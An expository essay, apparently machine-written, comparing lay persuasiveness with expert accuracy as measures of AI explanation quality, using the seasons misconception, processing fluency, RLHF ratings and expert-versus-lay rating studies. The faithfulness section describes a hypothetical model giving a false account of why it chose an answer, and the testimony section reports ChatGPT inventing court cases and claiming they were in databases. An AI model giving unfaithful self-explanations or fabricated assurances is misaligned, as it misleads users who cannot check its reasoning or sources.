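# Persuasiveness to lay audiences versus accuracy as measures of AI explanation quality

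## What it means to judge an explanation

Chatbots such as ChatGPT explain things on request, from the side effects of a medicine to the terms of a mortgage. Each runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce likely continuations of what a user types. The explanations are usually fluent, but the people who ask for them often can't check whether they are right. They are typically lay people, who may be well educated but have no training in the subject being explained. Experts, who wouldn't need the explanation, could check it against their own knowledge.

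To judge how well a model explains, an evaluator has to choose whom to ask. Lay readers can report whether an explanation convinced them, and experts can report whether it is correct. The two groups often like the same explanation, but they sometimes disagree because "a good explanation" can mean several things.

### What people want from an explanation

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of work in philosophy and the social sciences, Miller (2017) treats an explanation as an answer to a "why" question, but allows that "how" questions can call for explanations too. "Why" questions usually involve a comparison, even if it is unstated. Someone who asks why it is warm in July may mean "rather than cold, as in January" or "rather than freezing, as on Mars". Earth being nearer the Sun is part of a good answer only to the question about Mars.

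A statement can be true without being an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which may describe a species perfectly and explain nothing about it. Carl Hempel, the philosopher whose model dominated the modern debate, still required the statements that do the explaining to be true. In everyday speech, people use the word more loosely and talk of a "wrong explanation". Anyone who evaluates chatbots needs this looser usage because they hope to catch wrong explanations.

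According to Miller, people mostly ask for explanations to learn, so that they can predict and control what happens next. Often they also have a decision to make, as when a patient asks what a drug does before agreeing to take it. The person explaining may have a different aim. Miller notes that if that aim is to win trust, a convincing but less likely explanation could work better than the true cause.

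### Three answers to one question

Suppose a ten-year-old in the northern hemisphere asks why it is warmer in summer than in winter, and gets one of these answers.

- The distance answer: "The Earth's path round the Sun isn't a perfect circle. In summer we are nearer the Sun, so it is warmer."
- The tilt answer: "The Earth leans over a bit as it goes round the Sun. In summer our half leans towards the Sun, so the sunlight comes down on us more steeply and the days are longer."
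- The technical answer: "The axis is inclined 23.45° from the perpendicular to the orbital plane. Solar declination therefore varies annually, and with it noon solar altitude and day length at a given latitude, which together raise mean daily irradiance on a horizontal surface in summer."

(Declination is, in effect, the latitude where the Sun stands overhead at noon. Irradiance is the power of the sunlight reaching each square metre.)

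The distance answer is false, although its opening sentence is true. In *What Causes the Seasons?*, a page for children, NASA writes of the idea, "Although this idea makes sense, it is incorrect." According to the page, the Earth is nearest the Sun in January, at 91.4 million miles, and is 94.5 million miles away at its farthest. The two hemispheres also have opposite seasons, which their shared distance from the Sun could not produce.

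Sunlight weakens with the square of distance. The squared ratio of the July and January distances, (94.5 / 91.4)², is about 1.07, so the whole planet receives roughly 7% less sunlight in July than in January, a figure the television station KEYT also gives. The effect of tilt depends on latitude. NOAA's *Why does Earth have Seasons?*, a reading for schools from the US weather and ocean agency, gives the tilt as 23.45 degrees. At 45 degrees north, about the latitude of Minneapolis, that puts the noon Sun about 68 degrees above the horizon at the June solstice and 22 degrees in December. The sunlight on level ground is proportional to the sine of that angle, which is 0.93 in June and 0.37 in December. Tilt therefore makes noon sunlight there about two and a half times as strong in June as in December, not counting the longer days, whereas the greater distance in the northern summer reduces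 it by about 7%.

Yet the distance answer convinces people. In the 1988 film *A Private Universe*, Schneps and Sadler asked graduating Harvard seniors what causes the seasons, and the students confidently gave that answer. One of them had taken several physics classes. *Exploring the reasons for the seasons using Google Earth* (2016) reports that 21 of the 23 students, alumni and staff in the film were wrong about the seasons or the phases of the Moon. It also cites a study in which only 4 of 20 working teachers had a scientifically valid picture of how the Earth moves in space. A degree, or even a job teaching the subject, is weak evidence that someone can act as an expert on a particular question.

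### Accuracy, plausibility, persuasiveness and understanding

An explanation is accurate if what it says about its subject is true, allowing for simplifications suited to the audience. The tilt answer leaves out nearly everything in the technical one but is still accurate, because a child who later learns the rest won't have to unlearn anything. The distance answer is inaccurate, because the fact that the Earth is nearest the Sun in January contradicts it. Some explanations fall in between. "Our half leans towards the Sun" might lead a child to picture the Earth rocking to and fro over the year, when the axis keeps pointing the same way, so a strict expert might ask for another sentence.

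Plausibility is how reasonable and believable an explanation seems to a reader. Persuasiveness is how far it makes its audience accept what it says, whether or not it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) observed in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often treat the words as synonyms. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking readers for a score, but to measure persuasiveness they have to compare what readers believed before and after. A Harvard senior who already holds the distance theory would find the distance answer very plausible, but it would not persuade that student of anything new.

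True and sensible arguments can also fail to persuade. Teachers often point out that Australia has its summer in December to show that the Earth's distance from the sun doesn't cause the seasons. *Exploring the reasons for the seasons using Google Earth* argues that this often fails to persuade students, because most of them live in one hemisphere and know the seasons as a change over time rather than between places. Their textbooks also draw the Earth's orbit at a slant, which makes it look like a long oval. The real orbit is so close to a circle that a scale drawing from above, 300 units wide, would be 299.958 units tall.

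The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports that, for several philosophers, to understand a thing is to grasp how its parts depend on one another, well enough to handle new cases. A mechanic who understands engines, for example, can make sense of one they have never seen. The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone has this grasp. People commonly think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, but get it badly wrong when they have to explain it.

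In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) argues that a person must grasp a correct explanation, not merely have it, and ties grasp to the ability to recognise instances of the properties the explanation mentions. A child could memorise the technical answer without being able to recognise any instance of declination. The vocabulary might even mislead students, who may connect the Sun's "altitude" with height above sea level, and so with moving closer to the Sun.

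Asking a child what season it is in Australia in December tests whether the child has understood an explanation or only agreed with it, because none of the three answers mentions Australia. A child who accepted the distance answer should say winter, the same as at home. A child who understood the tilt answer can work out that when one half of the Earth leans away from the Sun, the other half leans towards it, so it is summer there.

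### How two panels might rank the answers

Suppose a panel of adults who haven't studied astronomy ranks several answers by how convincing they are, and a panel of astronomers ranks the same answers by how correct they are. The rankings below are invented but plausible.

| Answer | Lay panel: most convincing | Expert panel: most correct | Could the child answer the Australia question? |
|---|---|---|---|
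| Distance | 1st | 3rd | No, the child would say winter |
| Tilt | 2nd | 2nd | Yes, with some thought |
| Technical | 3rd | 1st | Probably not |

Neither panel ranks the tilt answer first, though it is the only one that would help the child. Averaging the two panels' rankings does not put it first either, because all the answers tie with an average rank of two.

Small changes to the set-up would change the table. If the astronomers knew that the reader was ten, most would probably rank the tilt answer first. Lay adults who remembered the tilt from school would rank it above distance, and their panel would look like good judges of astronomy even though they could only judge what they already knew. Jargon could instead lead lay raters to favour a worse answer. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) describe a medical diagnosis in which technical terms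 impress a lay reader while a doctor spots flawed reasoning or invented content. They conclude that researchers should take the rater's expertise into account when collecting plausibility ratings.

### When a model explains its own answer

All of this concerns explanations of the world. A user can also ask a model why it gave a particular answer, and researchers call the reply a self-explanation. The property that matters for a self-explanation is faithfulness, meaning whether it matches how the model produced the answer.

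An explanation can be accurate about its subject without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model picks option B, "tilt", in a multiple-choice quiz because B was the correct answer to the previous five questions, but explains its choice by describing the angle of sunlight. Everything it says about the Earth is accurate, but it has given a false account of why it chose B. *Benchmarking Faithfulness (2023)* quotes a definition in which the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu warns against confusing a description of the model's decision with the right argument for the task. A model can also get the answer wrong and faithfully report the bad reasoning behind it.

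Neither of the two panels could judge faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to check its account of itself, they would not need the account, so human ratings can only measure plausibility. They extend the warning to measures of how well people perform with the system's help. They imagine software that is supposed to highlight the words behind a model's decision, but instead highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust decisions with highlighted punctuation and would make better choices, even though the highlighting never reflected the model's reasoning.

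The problem has persisted as models have improved. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility (2024)* described self-explanations as plausible by default and criticized most evaluations for looking only at plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)* also distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, and adds that researchers still assess faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions.

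Herrewijnen and colleagues add a third property, actionability, which is how far an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act on them. They consider self-explanations highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially very actionable. They suggest treating them as arguments for a person to weigh, so that a model might set out the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with that suggestion. A doctor weighing evidence about a patient needs it to be accurate, but can use it whether or not it reflects the model's own reasoning. The paper is a position piece and includes no user tests of these ideas.

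### Whose ratings train a chatbot

The choice of judge matters in training as well as in evaluation, because developers use people's ratings to shape what a chatbot says. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation (2026)* describes the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators rank several outputs of a model, and the developer uses their combined rankings to build a reward model, which predicts how people would score an output. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce more high-scoring outputs. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an ancestor of ChatGPT, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback (2022)*. Annotators are typically crowdsourced workers, and they often disagree. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)* gives agreement rates of 76% at OpenAI and 63% at Anthropic.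 Users supply ratings too, and OpenAI added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training signal in an April 2025 update. Some developers now pay specialists, and Palazzolo reports in *Where Reinforcement Learning is Going* that this kind of training typically involves human experts. If the people doing the ranking prefer the distance answer, the reward model learns to score it highly.

### Two simple positions

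Only the audience can report being lost, but their judgment doesn't establish whether an explanation is true, at least where they cannot check, or whether they have understood it or only feel that they have. The case for making them the judge is that an explanation is for somebody. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* describes a philosophical tradition that supports this view by looking at an explanation's use in answering questions and furthering understanding between two people. Hempel objected that an answer can resolve someone's perplexity and still be inadequate for science, and the distance answer is an example.

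The opposite view is that experts should judge explanations, since they can at least reject the distance answer. But an accurate explanation may fail to persuade its readers, and experts are not well placed to notice. Miller makes this criticism of his own field, where the specialists who understand a system best decide what counts as a good explanation of it for everyone else. He describes this with a borrowed phrase, "the inmates running the asylum". Telling experts to imagine a ten-year-old would help, but they would have to guess what a ten-year-old can follow, and people who know a subject tend to overestimate this. In a 1993 survey cited in *Exploring the reasons for the seasons using Google Earth*, teachers predicted that their students' test scores would rise twice as much as they did.

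## Why a convincing explanation can be wrong

Attentive, intelligent readers who prefer a false explanation may be applying standards that usually serve them well and that scientists use too. Philosophers have described some of these standards, and psychologists have measured the feelings that go with them.

### Lovely and likely explanations

People often decide what to believe by asking what would best explain the facts. A detective, for example, blames Moriarty because his guilt would explain the fingerprints and bloodstains better than anyone else's would. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, pointed out that "best" can mean either "likeliest", the explanation that is most probably correct, or "loveliest", the one that would provide the most understanding if it were correct.

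An explanation can be likely to be true without helping us understand much. Opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power", which is surely true but explains almost nothing. A conspiracy theory is often the reverse, since a single secret plot would explain dozens of odd events but is unlikely to exist.

Lipton suggests that an explanation may be lovely because it covers many kinds of event, accounts for them precisely, describes a mechanism, unites things that seemed unrelated, or simplifies our picture of the world. A lay reader can notice most of these qualities just by reading the explanation. The distance explanation of the seasons is simple and has a mechanism, and nothing in its wording shows that it is false.

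According to Lipton, scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, and lovelier hypotheses do tend to be better supported. He admits that it is unclear why this should work, asking, "Why should we suppose that ours is the loveliest of all possible worlds?" But the scientists he describes also compare rival explanations and collect evidence. Ignaz Semmelweis, who investigated a deadly fever among women giving birth in a nineteenth-century hospital, noticed that nearly all the cases were in one of its two maternity wards. That ruled out causes common to both. He came to suspect the medical students, who examined women in the affected ward straight after performing autopsies, and the fever subsided when he made them disinfect their hands. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually gets one explanation, with no rival explanation or comparison case to test it against, so it is the best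 available by default.

### The feeling of understanding

A good explanation feels right. The philosopher Charles Peirce compared the moment of acceptance to turning a key in a lock. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, replies that alchemists surely had the same feeling, as did the Roman physician Galen when he attributed melancholy to black bile. The feeling can also do harm, because people who have it may stop looking for other explanations.

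Trout traces the feeling partly to hindsight. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were. Later they asked the same people to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84% showed hindsight bias, remembering their estimates as closer to the outcome than they had been. Explanations also come after the fact, when the outcome already seems obvious. Research found that people in trouble are less likely to get help from a bystander when more bystanders are present. To demonstrate the effect of hindsight, Trout suggests telling a colleague the opposite and waiting for the colleague to explain why it is true. The blog post *Hindsight devalues science* similarly presents a list of reversed findings, and one reader commented that they had instantly believed most of them.

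The other source is overconfidence. In a 1977 study that Trout cites, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, or about 99% sure, they were right 73% of the time. At odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right only 85% to 90% of the time. Physicists, economists and demographers have shown the same bias about their own subjects, so training does not remove it.

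These figures are weaker evidence against trusting confidence than Trout suggests. People were right more often when they gave longer odds, so their confidence was somewhat informative, though much less than they supposed. Trout's stronger claim, that the feeling of understanding is unrelated to accuracy, relies on historical cases he picked because the theories were false. He also acknowledges that Darwin found natural selection "so satisfactory". He thinks the feeling is a guide to accuracy only when the person already has a good theory of the subject. An astronomer might therefore trust it when reading about the seasons, but a lay reader has no such theory.

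People also misjudge how much they understand in the first place. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe their procedure:

1. Participants learned to rate understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
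3. They wrote a step-by-step account of how four of the things work, with each step causing the next.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of a mechanism lower after trying to explain it. Gaviria and Corredor cite one calculation that puts the drop at about half a standard deviation. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta. Later studies found the same illusion of understanding in children, and in graduates asked about the subject of their own degree.

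Researchers still disagree about what causes the illusion of understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. For example, someone who can pair a phone with a speaker may know nothing about short-range radio. Other people's knowledge may add to the illusion. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* reports that when economists understand a process, many non-experts come to think they understand it too. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* extends this to anything a person could look up or ask an AI about, and predicts that easier access will make the illusion worse.

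The illusion of explanatory depth concerns how deeply people understand something, so it doesn't prove that readers accept false explanations. But it does undermine the common practice of rating a chatbot by asking users whether an answer helped them understand. Rozenblit and Keil's participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding only after they had tried to explain something, and users can click a thumbs-up without trying to explain anything.

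### Why easy reading feels true

People are more likely to accept a statement as true when it is easy to process, even if the ease has nothing to do with its content (Schwarz, 2023). Psychologists call this feeling of ease "processing fluency".

*The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) reviews experiments on what makes statements seem true. People judged statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" true more often when the text contrasted strongly with the screen's background. They also judged the rhyming "Birds of a feather flock together" truer than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". Repetition also makes statements seem truer. In one experiment, participants heard statements from a man and a woman, and knew that everything one of them said was false. Later, they were still more likely to call those false statements true than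 statements they had never heard.

People seem to learn from experience to trust statements that are easy to read. In a 2007 experiment, Unkelbach trained some participants on statements where the easily read ones were always false. Those participants later trusted the statements that were harder to read.

Reber and Unkelbach defend the habit, using Bayes' theorem:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

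Here P(true | fluent) is the probability that a statement is true given that it is easy to process. If repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent, the two fluency terms cancel, which leaves P(true), the share of the statements a person encounters that are true. If that share is 90%, a fluent statement is 90% likely to be true, so it is reasonable to believe it.

But fluency contributes nothing to this result, because the 90% doesn't depend on how the statement reads. Fluency helps only if true statements are more fluent than false ones. Reber and Unkelbach think they often are, since a pyramid's height has many possible wrong figures and only one right one, so people should see the right one more often. A chatbot weakens this connection because it can state a wrong height as fluently as the right one.

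### How much lay approval proves

The argument against relying on lay approval can now be set out in steps.

1. Lay readers decide whether to accept an explanation mainly by features they can perceive, such as simplicity, a mechanism, easy wording and a fit with what they already believe.
2. A wrong explanation can have these features to nearly the same degree as a right one.
3. Lay readers cannot check the explanation against their own knowledge of the subject.
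4. They therefore accept wrong explanations nearly as often as right ones.
5. An observation supports a claim only to the extent that it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false.
6. A lay reader's acceptance is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is accurate.

The research on loveliness and fluency supports the first step, and the fifth is ordinary probability. The second and third depend on the writer and the topic. For example, a human crank may write too badly to convince readers, and most adults can check an explanation of how to boil an egg. The argument applies best to well-written explanations of unfamiliar subjects, which are much of what people ask chatbots for.

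The strength of the evidence is given by the likelihood ratio:

P(accept | right) / P(accept | wrong)

Suppose 80% of a chatbot's explanations are right, and lay readers accept 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 explanations, they accept 720 of the 800 right ones and 160 of the 200 wrong ones. Of the 880 they accept, about 82% are right, compared with 80% of all 1,000. False trust, the share of accepted explanations that are wrong, is about 18%.

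Calculating with odds gives the same result. The odds that an explanation is right start at 4 to 1, and multiplying them by 1.125 gives 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. The table compares these readers with two other invented judges.

| Judge | Accepts if right | Accepts if wrong | Ratio | Chance an accepted answer is right, if 80% are right overall | The same, if 50% are right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
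| Trusting lay reader | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 82% | 53% |
| Suspicious lay reader | 45% | 40% | 1.125 | 82% | 53% |
| Expert | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 97% | 90% |

A suspicious reader accepts half as many explanations as a trusting one, but the explanations they accept are no more likely to be right. If warning people to be careful with chatbots only makes them reject more answers, both right and wrong, it doesn't improve their discrimination, which is how much more often they accept right answers than wrong ones.

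A high approval score can also reflect the base rate of correct answers. If a chatbot is right 97% of the time, nearly every answer its users accept will be right, even if they can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Such users would approve the chatbot's answers just as often on a topic where it was usually wrong.

Adding more raters is a limited remedy because lay readers tend to share the same misconceptions, so their judgments aren't independent. If ten trusting readers did judge independently and all accepted an explanation, the ratio would be 1.125 to the tenth power, or about 3.2, and the chance that the explanation was right would rise from 80% to 93%. But when a wrong explanation matches a popular belief, as with the seasons, lay readers may even accept it more often than the right one. The ratio then falls below 1, and their approval lowers the chance that the explanation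 is right.

In this example, an evaluator learns more from a rejection than from an acceptance. The readers rejected 120 explanations, of which 80 were right, so a rejection lowers the chance that an explanation is right from 80% to 67%. An expert looking for mistakes could sensibly start with the rejected explanations.

### The case for lay judgment

Lay readers may be better judges than this suggests. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber propose that people reason mainly to devise arguments that persuade others and to evaluate the arguments others give them. On this theory, people are lazy and one-sided when they defend their own views, but more demanding when someone else is trying to convince them, as when they read a chatbot's explanation.

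Critics reply that people without training are often also poor at evaluating arguments. Even a good judge of arguments may be unable to check a premise. The argument "Fires feel hotter close up, and we are closer to the Sun in summer, so summer is hotter" is easy to follow, but a reader can't fault it without knowing when the Earth is nearest the Sun. The theory also predicts that people will reason best when they disagree and have to answer one another. Unlike a jury, which hears from opposing lawyers, someone reading a chatbot's explanation normally gets no opposing argument.

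Lay readers are more reliable when they report that they are lost. Hindsight bias may be one reason experts overestimate what novices can follow, because a step that took the experts months to grasp looks obvious afterwards. An accurate explanation that nobody in its audience understands has failed. Trout quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who required that the person receiving an explanation understand and believe it. By that standard, a correct account of a vaccine's risks also fails if a parent understands it but doesn't believe it.

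Trout would rather have an accurate explanation, however opaque, than an inaccurate one that makes people feel they understand. This is reasonable in science, where a community of specialists can use a theory that no single member fully understands. But a patient alone with a chatbot can't rely on other people's understanding, so the patient needs an explanation that is both accurate and clear.

### When a simplification becomes a misconception

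In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete, because events have many causes and each cause works only under certain conditions. An expert who marked explanations down for every omission would therefore fail all of them.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin goes further and defends some outright falsehoods, which she calls "felicitous". The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up no room and didn't attract one another. Both assumptions are false, but at ordinary pressures the error is small enough for engineers to ignore, and the law shows clearly how pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another. Elgin makes a similar case for teaching. A child who thinks humans descended from apes has a cruder idea than a biologist, who would say that humans and today's apes share an ancestor, but the child still understands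 more than someone who thinks humans didn't evolve.

If some falsehoods in an explanation are harmless, an evaluator needs a way to identify the harmful ones. One possible test is whether the explanation leads learners to wrong predictions on the questions it is meant to help them answer.

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that antibiotics kill bacteria. Some antibiotics only stop bacteria from multiplying, but the simplification is harmless because a patient who knows that a virus causes colds will still correctly predict that antibiotics won't cure one. "Antibiotics kill germs" is hardly any shorter, but it would lead the same patient to expect a cure. This version creates a misconception about when to take antibiotics, which is what the explanation is meant to settle.

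According to a popular explanation of flight, air passing over the curved top of a wing has farther to go, must speed up to rejoin the air below, and so presses down less. A learner would infer that a plane can't fly upside down, but stunt pilots do it regularly. Faster air above the wing does go with lower pressure there, but the two streams don't have to meet again.

Elgin's example shows why the range matters. "Humans descended from apes" passes if the aim is to teach a seven-year-old that species change. It fails for an older pupil learning how living species are related, who might conclude that chimpanzees are our ancestors. Whoever designs the test has to set the range beforehand, or a careless explainer could excuse any mistake by declaring it out of range.

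The test needs both experts and beginners, because experts can tell which predictions are wrong but may not guess which ones a beginner will make. Passing the test doesn't prove that an explanation is true. Ptolemy's astronomy put the Earth at the centre of the universe and still predicted fairly well where the planets would appear. As Lipton notes, any set of successful predictions is compatible with many rival theories. So an expert would still have to confirm that the simplified account keeps the right causes.

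### Taking a chatbot's word for it

Lay people accept most of what they know about the world on someone else's word. According to *Folkscience* (Keil, 2003), people manage with sketchy theories of their own partly because they have some ability to judge who knows what, and they rely on it. Philosophers call knowledge gained this way testimony. It normally depends on the speaker being both competent and sincere, which a listener can often judge without knowing the subject.

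In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus describes five cues people use when reading claims online and argues that chatbots weaken all of them.

- **Authority.** Readers trust established sources. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be an authority because it has a model of how people talk and none of the world, so it is indifferent to truth.
- **Style.** People who write like physicists usually know some physics, because they picked up both together. A chatbot can produce the style without the knowledge.
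- **Content.** Readers can reject what is plainly absurd. ChatGPT once told Magnus that the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" took its name from James, Popper and Lewis. But a claim that merely sounds sensible earns little trust, since a chatbot may present a guess in the same tone as a fact.
- **Calibration.** Readers can test a source on matters they know and then trust it on the rest. ChatGPT gave Magnus good answers about a well-known argument in the philosophy of science and often terrible ones about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a closely related idea that only a handful of papers mention by that name.
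- **Sampling.** Readers can compare several sources. Asking the same chatbot again adds little, and a reader who consults other sources anyway may not need the chatbot.

Some of this is out of date. Magnus's examples come from a 2023 version of ChatGPT. That year, a judge fined two lawyers for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. It had told one of them that the cases were in legal databases, which it could not search. Chatbots can now search the web and link to what they find, so a reader can check a source in seconds, but has to open the link to do so. The claim that a chatbot has no model of the world is also open to dispute. Magnus himself discusses a language model, trained only on games of Othello, that formed an internal representation of the board.

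His point about style doesn't depend on that claim. Even a chatbot that knows a great deal can write just as smoothly about subjects it knows little about, so readers can't tell from the style which answers to doubt.

Magnus concludes that people should trust a chatbot only if they have a reason they can explain. A good track record would be one. If a chatbot had correctly answered 98 of the last 100 questions about drug interactions, a patient could reasonably believe its next answer without understanding any pharmacology. Magnus objects that such figures vary with the chatbot, the version, the topic and even the wording of the question, so a figure for one chatbot's history answers wouldn't help this patient. A pharmacist or a doctor would also have to mark the 100 answers.

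## Studies in which experts and lay people rate explanations

If lay readers judge an explanation mainly by features they can perceive, they should overlook faults that an expert would notice. Researchers can test this by asking experts and lay readers to rate the same explanations.

### Explanations with irrelevant neuroscience

This study design predates chatbots. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues tested whether irrelevant facts about the brain make people less critical of an explanation's logic. They wrote a good and a bad explanation for each of 18 findings from psychology. A good explanation gave a reason for the finding, and a bad one only restated it. They then made a second version of every explanation by adding neuroscience that explained nothing further.

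One of the findings was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. Someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of people know this, when the true figure is 50%. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view, while the bad one only restated the finding, that people make more mistakes judging what others know than what they know themselves. The neuroscience versions also included the claim that brain scans point to circuitry in the frontal lobe.

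*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study in which 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts rated how satisfying explanations were, from −3 to +3. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students, but not to experts, who liked the good explanations less when they contained it.

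The bad explanations were empty rather than false. Readers can notice that an explanation is empty without knowing any neuroscience, and the novices often did. Someone reading a false explanation of the seasons has no such clue. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how well people follow an argument, but weaker evidence about how well they detect factual mistakes.

There is also some doubt about why the neuroscience worked. The British magazine *The Psychologist* suggested that the extra words may simply have hidden the repetition. But when Väth and colleagues put the neuroscience in a separate sentence, leaving the wording of the explanation unchanged, less expert readers still gave higher ratings when it was there. Length is another possible cause. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, a follow-up with 322 people, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins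 (2015) found that people did prefer longer explanations, but that neuroscience raised satisfaction separately. When they asked 255 people to compare a good and a bad explanation directly, people usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. A third group of 159 responded in the same way to any mention of the brain, with or without jargon.

A related claim, that pictures of brains are especially persuasive, has less support. The critical review *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* found little evidence for it and noted that Weisberg and colleagues had not used pictures.

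### What the replications add

Väth and colleagues repeated the experiment in two forms. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students at the University of Göttingen each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to +2. The good explanation without neuroscience scored highest, at 0.83, and adding neuroscience lowered its score to 0.28. The bad explanation scored close to zero with or without neuroscience. This pattern became stable only after about 400 students had answered. Results varied widely between single classes of 50 or 60, so rating studies with 20 participants may be unreliable.

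The other replication was online and used all 18 findings. Its 430 participants ranged from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience, and each rated up to four explanations. Irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings given by people with less expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise grew. A meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, which Väth and colleagues cite, pooled 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants and found a mild but clear effect on lay people.

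Expertise helped less with the more basic task of telling a good explanation from a bad one. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants gave good explanations an average of 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and this gap did not grow significantly with expertise. Some academics with years of experience gave 2 or 3 points to an explanation that only repeated the finding. The gap had been wider in 2008, at 1.16 points, and it was 2.19 points among the experts in a 2019 experiment by Hopkins and colleagues, though those experts' ratings varied a good deal. So training in a field seems to protect people from being impressed by its vocabulary, but doesn't reliably make them read more critically.

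The online ratings also varied about as much between the 18 findings as between good and bad explanations. If an evaluator tests a chatbot on only a few questions, the ratings may therefore depend more on which questions were chosen than on how well the chatbot explains.

### Experts and lay people on a model's explanations

Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, applied the same idea to text written by a language model. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable.) Their material came from an earlier system in which a predictive program judged whether a person should get a loan or was at risk of diabetes. Users could then ask questions about the prediction. The system answered by filling in prewritten templates with one of four kinds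 of explanation:

- **Feature importance:** how much each fact about the person, such as income or blood sugar, pushed the prediction up or down.
- **Counterfactual:** what would have had to be different for the prediction to change.
- **Similar cases:** other people with comparable data.
- **Domain knowledge:** general facts about lending or diabetes that support or count against the prediction.

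The researchers took 20 snippets of dialogue, five of each kind, and had an OpenAI model write a new answer to the user's question. (The paper calls it GPT-4.1 in one place and GPT-4o in another.) They gave the model the same information the template had used and told it to add nothing. Nine experts (AI researchers and practitioners) and eleven lay people from the researchers' networks then saw the template answer and the model's answer together, in random order. They rated both from 1 to 5 for coherence, plausibility, usefulness and factual correctness. The table gives the average scores.

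| | Experts, template | Experts, model | Lay people, template | Lay people, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness, all 20 | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Correctness: counterfactual | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| Correctness: similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
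| Correctness: domain knowledge | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |
| Correctness: feature importance | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

Experts and lay people both found the model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful, even though the experts also found them less correct.

Feustel and colleagues' figures support the conclusion that experts noticed a difference in correctness between the model's answers and the templates, and that lay people did not. The paper reports that lay people, unlike experts, rated the model's answers as more correct, but the lay difference is only 0.2 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.42). If lay people saw no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 42% of the time.

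The two groups gave the model's answers almost the same score for correctness, 3.82 and 3.79, but lay people scored the templates nearly a full point lower than experts did. The templates were sometimes technical and poorly phrased, and lay people may have mistaken awkward wording for error. That would explain the averages at least as well as Feustel and colleagues' view that the lay raters trusted fluent text too much. Lay people also scored the templates lower than experts did in every other category, so some of the difference may only reflect how they used the scale.

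The model did worst on feature importance, where experts gave it 2.35. The original system drew a bar chart and flipped its axis to make it easier for lay users to read. The model received this chart as text with a note about the direction of the bars, but its answers sometimes contradicted the note and described helpful factors as harmful. Lay people also scored these answers lower than the templates (3.29 against 3.91), though the difference could be due to chance. They still preferred the model's answers overall. If the difference is real, these raters partly noticed the errors but chose the better-written answers anyway.

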